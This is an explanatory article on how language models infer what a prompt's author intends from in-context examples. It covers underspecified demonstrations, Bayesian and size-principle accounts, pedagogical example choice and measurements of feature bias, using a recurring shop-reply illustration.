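# How Language Models Read Intent from the Examples in a Prompt

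## What an example in a prompt leaves open

A language model is a program that predicts what text follows a given text, called a prompt. A prompt can include examples as well as a question or an instruction. A shop's prompt, for instance, might contain customers' messages with the replies the shop would want to send, followed by a new message that needs a reply. The model's output then tends to resemble the examples, often closely enough that nobody has to write out any rules. But examples nearly always share more properties than their author had in mind, and the prompt seldom shows which of those properties should reappear in the next answer. Since about 2020, researchers have studied how models resolve this ambiguity and how often the result matches what the author wanted.

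### Prompts, demonstrations and in-context learning

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how a language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a chunk of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model predicts again with that token added to the text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the output or reaches a length limit. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with smaller shares for thousands of other tokens. Everything earlier in the text affects these probabilities, so changing a prompt changes the output. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout.

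A demonstration, also called an example, a shot or an exemplar, is a worked case inside a prompt, usually an input paired with the output the prompt's author wants. The new case at the end is the query. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives a short example: the line "Night: Noche", then "Morning:" with the answer left blank. The request for Spanish is never stated and is conveyed only by the relation between "Night" and "Noche".

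The practice got its name, and most of its early fame, from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used "in-context learning" to mean specifying a task through the prompt. The model receives an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and completes further cases by predicting what comes next, with no change to its weights. OpenAI had tried this earlier with GPT-2, but the results were poor, including a score of 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the paper's terms, a zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. "Few-shot" now usually means a handful. The main alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically required thousands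 of labelled examples for each new task.

On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no demonstrations and 41.5% with many. The demonstrations could hardly have supplied the facts needed for other questions, so a good part of the gain probably came from showing what kind of answer would count as correct. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model was unfamiliar with the style of the answers.

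LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. A model that only predicts text has no indication that the passage ends after one more word, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 reached 86.4% accuracy with fill-in-the-blank demonstrations, against 76.2% with none, and Brown and colleagues credited the demonstrations with conveying that the answer had to be exactly one word. The two conditions also used different formats, so the gap is not purely the effect of the examples. Accuracy with a single demonstration was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern. For the smallest model in the series, the fill-in-the-blank format cut accuracy by almost 20%.

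"Learning" may be the wrong word for what a model does with the examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and Schulhoff and colleagues call the word misleading because a prompt may only specify a skill the model already has. If the examples mostly select among things the model can already do, the practical risk for someone writing a prompt is that the examples select the wrong one.

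### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, so it treated an instruction as more text to complete. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example from Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On the open web, a request like that could well be part of a list of similar requests, so the next item in the list would be a natural continuation. Leike said, "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

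OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to GPT-3's training, which rewarded it for predicting the next word of internet text, not for doing what a user asks. The remedy was a second round of training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors next ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its scores served as the reward in the last stage of training. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answers the Moon question by saying that people went there, took pictures and sent them back.

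Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. So demonstrations gave GPT-3 some of the benefit of instruction tuning, but far from all of it, at least on the requests OpenAI's customers were sending at the time. Some of the contractors' earliest training prompts also paired an instruction with several worked examples, so InstructGPT models had practice reading demonstrations as part of a request.

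Both of those models are now obsolete, but the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models still applies. Barolo gives the same question to both versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small recent model from Mistral. The base version continues the text, while the instruction-tuned version answers the question. Nearly all the assistants the public uses are instruction-tuned.

### Three replies from a shop

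Suppose a shop owner wants a model to answer customers' messages. She takes three replies that she wrote herself and puts them in the prompt, each below the message it answered. The first customer had received a cracked mug, the second a late parcel and the third a jumper in the wrong size, and all three wanted money back. Her replies:

- "We're sorry your mug arrived cracked. Your refund will reach your card within five days."
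- "Apologies for the late parcel. We have refunded the postage you paid."
- "Sorry about the mix-up over the size. Send the jumper back and we will refund the full price."

The three example replies all concern refunds, are two sentences long, and open with an apology. The next message in the queue asks whether the shop opens on Sundays. Each rule in the table below fits all three replies.

| A rule that fits all three replies | What it gives for the Sunday question |
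|---|---|
| Be brief, and apologise when the shop has made a mistake | "Yes, from ten to four." |
| Open every reply with an apology | "Sorry for any inconvenience. We open on Sundays from ten to four." |
| Write exactly two sentences | "Yes, we open on Sundays. Our hours are ten to four." |
| Answer refund requests and leave other messages to the owner | No reply |
| Give every customer a refund | "Thank you for writing. We have refunded your last order." |

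Any reader would reject the last rule from general knowledge of how shops stay in business, although nothing in the replies excludes it. A sensible owner might want any of the other four.

An intended feature is a property of the demonstrations that the author wants carried over to new cases. An incidental feature is one the demonstrations happen to share but the author did not mean to convey. Whether a feature is intended depends on the author, not the text. This owner may care about the apologies and have given no thought to length. Another owner, whose replies go out as text messages, could paste in the same three demonstrations and care only about length. The two prompts would be identical, and a model that served one owner well would fail the other.

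The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of features the examples share. If the topic, the length and the apology can each be either binding on every new reply or not, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and the three replies fit all of them. Her replies also share the word "we" or "your", the absence of the customer's name and the fact that the customer gets what they asked for. Counting these three features as well brings the total to 64. A fourth reply about a refund, in the same form, rules out none of them. But if she adds a two-sentence answer to a question about gift wrapping, with no apology, only two of the original eight remain, one where length matters and one where none of the three features does. The next section covers how probable each remaining reading is.

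Demonstrations that fit two or more rules equally well are underspecified. For classification, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) defines demonstrations as underspecified when two labeling rules, h₁ and h₂, satisfy h₁(x) = h₂(x) = y for every demonstration (x, y). In the paper's simplest case, positive film reviews are labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labeled 0, so the label could record sentiment or subject. Only an input on which the rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review, can show which rule a model has followed. Models often consistently favor one rule in such cases, a tendency called feature bias.

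People do no better when the information is missing. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, wrote sentences with two features each, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor place. They showed participants one sentence for each of two labels, with an instruction that left the deciding category blank. Participants scored about 50%, which is chance, except on negation (whether a sentence contains "not"), where they scored 100%, presumably because the word stands out to a human reader. When the instruction named the category, they scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Tamkin and colleagues also distinguish this ambiguity from the ordinary kind, in which the task is clear but the input is not, as when "her" in a sentence could refer to a nurse or a doctor.

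*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts that have the same template, queries and number of demonstrations but different example pairs. One task matched countries with sports and the other matched companies with people. A person paired with a company, for example, might be its founder or its current head. Pairs that identified the task gave higher accuracy than ambiguous pairs in both tasks, and the advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. Adding more examples with the same ambiguity is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

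An example doesn't specify which of its features the model should copy. People still use examples in prompts because tone, format and judgements such as when a complaint merits an apology are far easier to show than to describe. If the model copies the wrong feature, its output can be fluent but wrong, such as an apology to a customer who only asked about Sunday hours.

### Continuing a pattern and working out what the author wants

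Given the owner's three replies, a model could continue the visible pattern by writing two sentences that start with an apology and offer a refund, or it could work out what she wants from a reply and produce that. Vendors' advice touches on both. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* explains that the model tries to identify patterns and relationships in the examples and applies them, and tells users always to add clear instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends examples for steering format, tone and structure, and advises users to vary them so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns.

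Copying the pattern in a prompt's examples and inferring what the author wants usually lead to the same output, because authors choose examples that look like what they want, and most queries look like the examples. Suppose a shop owner's examples are all two-sentence replies that begin with an apology. If the next customer wants a refund for a broken teapot, a model would write that kind of reply whether it copied the pattern or made a reasonable guess at what the owner wants.

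Continuing the pattern and working from the owner's wishes lead to different replies when a query differs from the demonstrations in something they held constant. The Sunday question differs in topic, and a complicated warranty claim may need a reply longer than two sentences. The two approaches also lead to different replies when the demonstrations share a flaw. If the owner misspelt "receive" in all three replies, a model that continues the pattern will tend to repeat the misspelling, while one that works from her wishes will correct it. Even here her wishes can be unclear, since a shop might misspell a word on purpose as part of its brand.

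The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because predicting text well can require a good idea of who is writing it and why. If the prompt were a page from the shop's real correspondence, the most probable reply to the Sunday question would be the one the owner would have written, which presumably contains no apology. A perfect predictor of her letters would therefore behave as if it knew her intentions. An actual base model falls short of that, and after producing the reply it may go on to write the next customer's message, because that is how such a page continues. Both descriptions concern the model's outputs, not the processes inside it that produce them.

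Tamkin and colleagues found evidence that training with human feedback helps models use the feature a prompt's author intends. The large base models of 2022 performed poorly even when the instruction named the deciding feature. The largest models trained with human feedback came close to the human participants, but smaller models with the same kind of training did not, so size and training both seem to have mattered. A second test removed the instruction and increased the number of labelled sentences from zero to twenty. The best model beat the participants, though every model stayed well below an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples are enough to determine the task.

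These tests could separate the two behaviours only because they used inputs designed to make the candidate rules disagree. The shop owner is unlikely to test her prompt this way. If she tries it on ten old complaints about refunds, she will probably get ten good replies and learn nothing about how the model replies when somebody asks about Sundays.

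## Examples as evidence about what the author wants

The shop owner's three refund replies fit many rules, but some, such as a refund for every customer, are much less plausible than others. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, makes this judgement exact. The examples are the evidence, and each candidate rule is a hypothesis about what the author wants.

### Bayes' rule applied to a prompt

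Write h for a rule and X for the examples. Then:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of rule h before the learner sees any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is the author's rule. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each candidate rule, the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides the product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. These results are the rules' posterior probabilities, P(h | X).

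A rule that contradicts any example has a likelihood of zero, so the learner discards it, however plausible it was at the start. To judge a new case, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the remaining rules that cover it, without having to choose one rule. If "answer refund requests only" ends up with a posterior of 0.3 and "answer every topic" with 0.7, the chance that the owner wants an answer to the Sunday question is 0.7.

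The prior rules out universal refunds. The likelihood is harder to determine because it depends on how the examples got into the prompt, and prompts rarely include that information.

### How the owner picked her replies

Suppose there are only two possible rules. Under "refunds only", the model answers refund requests and leaves other messages to the owner, while under "all topics" it answers everything. Suppose also that "refunds only" has a prior probability of 0.05 and "all topics" 0.95, and that customers write about ten equally common topics, including refunds.

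The owner might have copied the last three messages to arrive, whatever they were about. Psychologists call this weak sampling, meaning that the cases turn up without regard to the rule, and the rule only determines what happens to each one. Three refund requests in a row have a 1 in 1,000 chance under both rules, because what the owner wants doesn't affect what customers write about. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and the odds stay at their prior value of 19 to 1 against "refunds only".

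Alternatively, she might have drawn her examples from the cases that her rule covers, which is called strong sampling. If she wants refund replies only, all three examples must be about refunds, so the likelihood is 1. If she wants every topic answered and drew each example's topic independently, the likelihood is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.001. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for "refunds only" and 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for "all topics", which is about 53 to 1 in favour of "refunds only" despite its low prior.

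But an owner in a hurry may open one folder of old correspondence and take all three replies from it. If she wants every topic answered, the chance that she opened the refunds folder is 1/10, and the other two replies are then certain to be about refunds as well. The products are now 0.05 and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the odds are about 0.53 to 1, and "all topics" is more likely. A single refund reply would have given the same odds, because the other two came from the same folder.

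| How the three replies got into the prompt | Likelihood under "refunds only" | Likelihood under "all topics" | Odds, "refunds only" to "all topics" | Chance that she wants the Sunday question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last three messages to arrive | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 to 1 | 95% |
| Three independent draws from the cases her rule covers | 1 | 0.001 | 53 to 1 | 2% |
| One topic, then three replies from it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 to 1 | 66% |

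The text of the prompt is the same in every row. A reader who assumes independent draws won't answer the Sunday question, but one who pictures the folder will, even though both do the arithmetic correctly.

### The size principle

Strong sampling has a compact general form, which Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, credit to Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001). If someone draws n examples at random from the cases a rule covers, and the rule covers |h| cases, the likelihood is

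P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

when every example fits the rule, and 0 otherwise. Rules that cover fewer cases therefore gain on broader ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Psychologists call this the size principle.

The standard illustration is the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum devised in the late 1990s. A participant sees a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 that a computer program has produced, and guesses which others it would produce. Given 2, 16 and 4, the rule might be "even numbers", which covers 50 numbers, or "powers of 2", which covers 7. The number 2 alone is 50/7, or about 7, times as likely under "powers of 2" as under "even numbers". All three numbers together are (50/7)³, or about 364, times as likely. A program producing even numbers could have produced 2, 16 and 4, but it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three to be powers of 2.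 The same reasoning applies to the owner's independent draws, with one topic in place of the powers of 2 and ten topics in place of the even numbers.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied the idea to how young children learn words. A child who hears the same new word used for three different Dalmatians has reason to think it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", although both meanings fit.

How well the size principle describes people in general is less settled. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for it across a varied collection of datasets, but call the case for treating it as a law far from conclusive. Results on the number game depend on the analysis. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that 606 people increasingly favoured the narrowest rule as the examples accumulated. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization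 in Humans and Large Language Models*, analysed the same answers with a wider set of candidate rules, including every interval, such as "20 to 30". Their Bayesian model fitted people's answers slightly better when they replaced the size-based likelihood with one that only checks whether the examples fit the rule.

### Examples chosen to teach

Even when examples are drawn at random from the correct cases, some can mislead, and an author who has a reader in mind can leave those out. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) describe a table with a green and a red block close together and a blue block further away. A teacher wants to demonstrate "blue next to green". Moving the blue block to the green one achieves this, but the blue block also ends up near the red one, so an observer can't tell which was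 the goal. Moving the green block to the blue one achieves the same goal without the ambiguity.

An observer can apply Bayes' rule to such a demonstration. The probability of a goal G after seeing a demonstration d is proportional to the prior of G multiplied by the probability of each action in turn for somebody pursuing G:

P(G | d) ∝ P(G) × π(a₁ | s₁, G) × π(a₂ | s₂, G) × …

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action taken, and π is the probability of that action. Before acting, a teacher can run the same calculation on her own plan to check which goal an observer would infer. Ho and colleagues (2016) studied the difference between doing a task and showing it, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report that demonstrations made with the observer in mind gave better results. In their own simulation, which used robot arms and 35 possible arrangements of blocks, they gave the teacher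 an extra reward whenever it could recover its own goal from its own movements, and trained the learner the same way. The teacher and learner learned faster than a pair without these rewards, especially when the teacher gave few demonstrations.

A learner who knows that the teacher is choosing carefully can draw stronger conclusions, and a teacher who knows that can choose differently again. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modelled this loop. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, write it as two linked equations, with L for the learner, T for the teacher and d for a set of examples:

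P_L(h | d) = P_T(d | h) × P_L0(h) / P_L(d)

P_T(d | h) = P_L(h | d) × P_T0(d) / P_T(h)

The learner's belief in a rule depends on how likely the teacher would be to choose these examples to teach it. The teacher's choice depends on how strongly the examples would make the learner believe the rule. P_L0(h) is the learner's prior over rules, P_T0(d) is the teacher's prior preference among examples (some are easier to write than others), and the denominators make the probabilities add up to 1.

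The shop example shows how the loop works. Suppose the owner can send one of two prompts, one with three refund replies and one with replies on three different topics. For simplicity, the reader starts with even odds on two rules, "refunds only" and "all topics". A reader who only eliminates contradicted rules gives each rule a probability of 1/2 after seeing the refund prompt, and is certain of "all topics" after seeing the mixed prompt. An owner who wants all topics answered chooses between the prompts in proportion to the probability each gives "all topics", 1/2 and 1, so she sends the refund prompt only a third of the time. An owner who wants refunds only must send the refund prompt. A reader who knows all this and receives the refund prompt reasons that an owner who wanted all topics answered would probably have sent the mixed one. Comparing 1 with 1/3, this reader gives "refunds only"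 a probability of 3/4. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 5/6, the next to 7/8, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

With a prior of 5% for "refunds only", the same recursion levels off at only 10%, if neither prompt is easier to write. A reader who begins 95% sure of "all topics" will hardly be misled by three refund replies, so even a considerate owner has little reason to avoid them, and their presence is weak evidence for "refunds only".

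Wang and colleagues show that several other theories are shortened versions of this loop. Rational speech act theory, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's choice of words, stops after one or two steps, as does the model of Ho and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also prove that, when both sides carry the recursion to its limit, small differences between their assumptions change the result only slightly. The shortened versions are much more sensitive to one side misjudging the other.

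Reasoning about the speaker can help a model follow instructions. In an early test with neural networks, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, gave a system the direction "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The basic version followed a long path that passed two objects but ended in the wrong place. A version that also estimated what a speaker would have written for each path stopped earlier, because someone describing the long path would more naturally have written "go to the sofa". Across their tasks, this method raised accuracy at following human instructions by up to 10 percentage points.

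Communication suffers when only one side reasons this way. In the simulations of *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), language learners with no model of the speaker struggled to learn from a speaker who relied on such inferences. Prompts can also fail in the opposite way. If the owner grabbed three replies from a folder and the reader assumes she chose them carefully to teach something, the reader will see intent in details she never considered.

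### Language models as implicit Bayesian learners

None of this requires a learner to do sums. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a base model could end up behaving as if it applied Bayes' rule. Their starting point is that documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that can work out which kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. They call the hidden property that shapes a whole document its concept. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" then gives the model evidence about the concept, and the prediction averages over the possible concepts:

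p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

If more examples concentrate p(concept | prompt) on the concept that the examples share, the model will act on that concept.

Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an idealised case. Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves step by step between unseen states and emits a word at each step, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. The language model fits this training distribution perfectly. The difficulty is that prompts don't look like the training documents, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof compares each wrong concept θ with the right one, θ*, through the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

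rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

The weight on the wrong concept, relative to the right one, is proportional to exp(n × rₙ(θ)). If rₙ settles at a negative value, that weight falls towards zero exponentially, as "all topics" did when the owner drew independently. With a value of −0.5, ten examples would multiply it by less than 0.01. Xie and colleagues showed that this happens when each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples remove. The prediction then approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

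Longer examples also help, because both the inputs and the outputs carry information about the concept. On this account, the topic, wording and length of the customers' messages are all evidence about what kind of text the prompt is, whether or not the owner meant them to be.

To check the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Networks trained on it responded to prompts more accurately as the examples grew longer and more numerous. In one setting with 64 examples, accuracy rose from 60% for a 4-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to 85% for a 16-layer one. The ability to learn from the examples depended on the structure of the training data, and did not appear when the data had only one concept or contained every possible word transition at random.

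### Objections to the Bayesian account

Some of the difficulties appear in Xie and colleagues' own results. In-context learning failed when they built prompts from five random concepts that were absent from training. This kind of learner selects among concepts it has already learned, so the account explains recognising a familiar task better than acquiring a new one. The order of examples should not matter to a learner that treats them as independent draws, yet rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theorem also assumes a perfect predictor and unlimited examples, whereas real prompts have a handful. Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions, and the 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes several such Bayesian accounts, including one that drops the restrictive conditions on the training data.

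Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test the idea more strictly on real models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They picture a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The invented patients contain no new information about the drug, so a Bayesian learner's forecast should be the same, on average, before and after generating them. This is the martingale property, and any learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have it.

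Falck and colleagues tested whether language models learn from examples as a Bayesian model would, using simple data from known sources. They showed Llama 2, Mistral and OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and had each model generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, they left that range more often. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. The uncertainty of some models also shrank too slowly as data accumulated.

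Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence against the strict hypothesis is good, but it doesn't rule out a looser version. They note that small errors accumulate over a long sequence. A learner with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step would lapse at least once in 63% of runs of 100 steps. Coin flips are also a poor stand-in for a shop's correspondence. GPT-3 stayed closer to the Bayesian standard on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be an effect of instruction tuning. If so, the theory describes base models better than the assistants most people use.

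Neither the theorem nor the coin flips address how an author chooses examples, which matters for inferring intent. Xie and colleagues assume strong sampling, meaning that the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one concept. Their theory doesn't cover an author who takes examples from a folder, or one who picks them to help the reader.

### Whether models treat examples as deliberately chosen

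Few researchers have directly tested what a language model assumes about how somebody chose the examples. The closest experiments use the number game. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave it to five models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, along with a version that used cities instead of numbers. The prompt listed values that a program had produced and asked whether it would also produce another. If a model applied the size principle, its answers should have matched the narrowest rule more closely as the list grew from one value to four, but only GPT-4o improved on longer lists, and only slightly. The models tended to accept everything. Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the number queries, compared with 24% for people.

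A lack of arithmetic knowledge doesn't explain this, at least for GPT-4o, which was nearly perfect when Padmanabhan and colleagues asked it about the properties of individual numbers. When they listed those properties in the prompt (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of 2 and so on), most of the models began to favour the narrowest rule as the list grew, and GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. They take this to mean that models need to have the candidate rules in the prompt. The result doesn't quite prove that the models make an assumption about sampling, because a model could give similar answers by accepting only numbers that share all the properties common to the examples, without assuming anything about how the program picked them.

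Bazigaran and Sohn found a different pattern in o1-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before it answers. They compared its answers with several Bayesian models, scoring the mismatch from 0 (identical) to 1. The version without the size principle fitted worst, at 0.65. The best, at 0.42, ignored priors and took the rule with the highest likelihood. o1-mini seems to apply the size principle too strongly. Shown only the number 15, it accepted 15 and almost nothing else, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. The set containing only 15 is the smallest rule that fits, so a learner that follows the size principle and ignores priors chooses it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised less systematically. Perhaps o1-mini's reasoning makes the candidate rules explicit, as the lists of properties did for GPT-4o, but neither study tested that.

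Newer models can settle on one rule just as quickly but choose a broad one. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, includes a round of the number game with 15, 39 and 35. When asked, 2 of 11 people agreed that 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each agreed in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so the size principle favours the range from 15 to 39 by 2³, or 8 to 1, before accounting for priors. A strong enough prior for "odd numbers" could outweigh that. *CogGym* also includes this case because the models disagreed so sharply with people, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

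In the number game, a machine produces the examples, and nobody is trying to teach. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests messages closer to an ordinary prompt, which name and define a criterion and then list cases that do and do not satisfy it. If the models reading these messages had made good use of careful selection, well-chosen cases should have conveyed more than arbitrary ones. But no method of choosing or writing examples beat arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. In one version, with 236 criteria, the measure of how much the messages conveyed rose from 0.046 bits with the definition alone to 0.048 with examples. However, the selection rule in that version found no suitable example for 131 of the criteria, and the definition may already have conveyed most of what the examples could add.

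There is better evidence that models can choose examples with a learner in mind. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a range of models act as teachers. Each model saw the route that an imaginary learner had taken through a network of paths with rewards, and could reveal one connection to help the learner plan a better route. For most of the models, a Bayesian teacher that works out which connections the learner doesn't know about described their choices better than simpler rules, such as pointing to the largest reward. The study did not test whether the same models, given a prompt with three refund replies, would consider why the owner had picked those three.

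## Which feature a model follows when the examples fit several

A model's answer to the Sunday question helps show which rule it inferred from the shop owner's three refund replies. Researchers measure feature bias the same way, using queries for which the candidate rules give different answers.

### A score for feature bias

Si and colleagues turned this into a number. For their film and restaurant reviews, let h₁ be the rule "label by sentiment" and h₂ the rule "label by subject". The test set, D_test, contains only the cases that separate the two, negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, the accuracy on a rule h is

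h-accuracy = (1 / |D_test|) × Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

The sum runs over the whole test set, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that agrees with sentiment on 900 of 1,200 such reviews has a sentiment accuracy of 75% and a subject accuracy of 25%. The two always add to 100%, because there are only two labels and the rules never agree. A score of 50% means no overall preference, though a model that guesses, or gives every input the same label, would also score 50%.

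For each pair of features, Si and colleagues used 16 demonstrations in random order, eight labeled 0 and eight labeled 1. The prompt used only the markers "Input:" and "Label:", so nothing in it named the task. They averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test cases, and corrected for any overall bias towards one label. They ran the tests in January 2023 on two GPT-3 models, davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-002 (an instruction-tuned model).

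Si and colleagues used texts from four standard tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic online comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They set each task's usual label against features such as length or capital letters. For the tasks with two texts, one competing feature was lexical overlap, meaning that all the words of one text also appear in the other.

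| Usual feature | Competing feature | davinci followed the usual feature | text-davinci-002 followed the usual feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Subject (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Lexical overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Yes or no answer | Lexical overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |

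Both models almost always followed sentiment over length or punctuation. The base model followed sentiment and subject about equally often, and on the tasks with two texts it usually followed the shallower feature. The instruction-tuned model followed the usual feature in every row, perhaps because its instruction tuning included similar tasks. Neither model favored one feature much on the toxic comments.

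The base model may score low on entailment because it can't judge whether one sentence follows from another, not because it prefers a different feature. Smaller models often do no better than chance on that task.

### Trying to change the preferred feature

An author who wants reviews sorted by their final punctuation mark has a problem if the model sorts them by sentiment 99% of the time. Si and colleagues tried four ways of pointing a model to the intended feature, each on its own:

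- Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1.
- An instruction at the top of the prompt that describes the feature and asks the model to use it.
- An explanation between each example and its label, from a fixed template: "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- Disambiguating examples. Half of the 16 demonstrations became cases on which the two rules disagree, with labels that follow the intended one.

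The next table gives the average h-accuracy for the intended feature with no intervention, then the change in percentage points. The averages for the usual feature leave out sentiment, because its h-accuracy was already close to the maximum.

| Prompt | Usual feature intended, davinci | Usual feature intended, text-davinci-002 | Competing feature intended, davinci | Competing feature intended, text-davinci-002 |
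|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped the base model, as expected of a model that treats an instruction as more text to continue. Every method helped the instruction-tuned model on average. Its best result for a competing feature was about 64%, with explanations, so it still went against the author's intention in more than a third of the test cases.

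The averages also hide large differences between features. These are the figures for text-davinci-002 on reviews, when the author wants something other than sentiment:

| Feature the author wants | No intervention | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
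| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

The 2.0% in the bottom row means that the model still followed sentiment in 98% of the test cases after the disambiguating examples were added. With those examples in the prompt, punctuation fits all 16 labels, while sentiment fits only eight, which is no better than chance. A learner that discards contradicted rules would drop sentiment at the first counterexample. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows. On that view, a list of reviews with two labels looks so much like sentiment classification that the labels themselves have little effect.

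A strong prior preference can't be the whole explanation, though. The model also preferred sentiment to subject by 92.4% to 7.6%, and the same kind of counterexample reversed that almost completely. Unlike punctuation and length, subject is part of a review's meaning, and Si and colleagues suspect that models find some shallow features harder to recognise. The results for lexical overlap fit this. When the intended feature was overlap rather than entailment, label words and instructions slightly lowered text-davinci-002's score, and disambiguating examples raised it only from 39.2% to 51.9%. The experiment doesn't separate a strong prior for one feature from difficulty in detecting the other.

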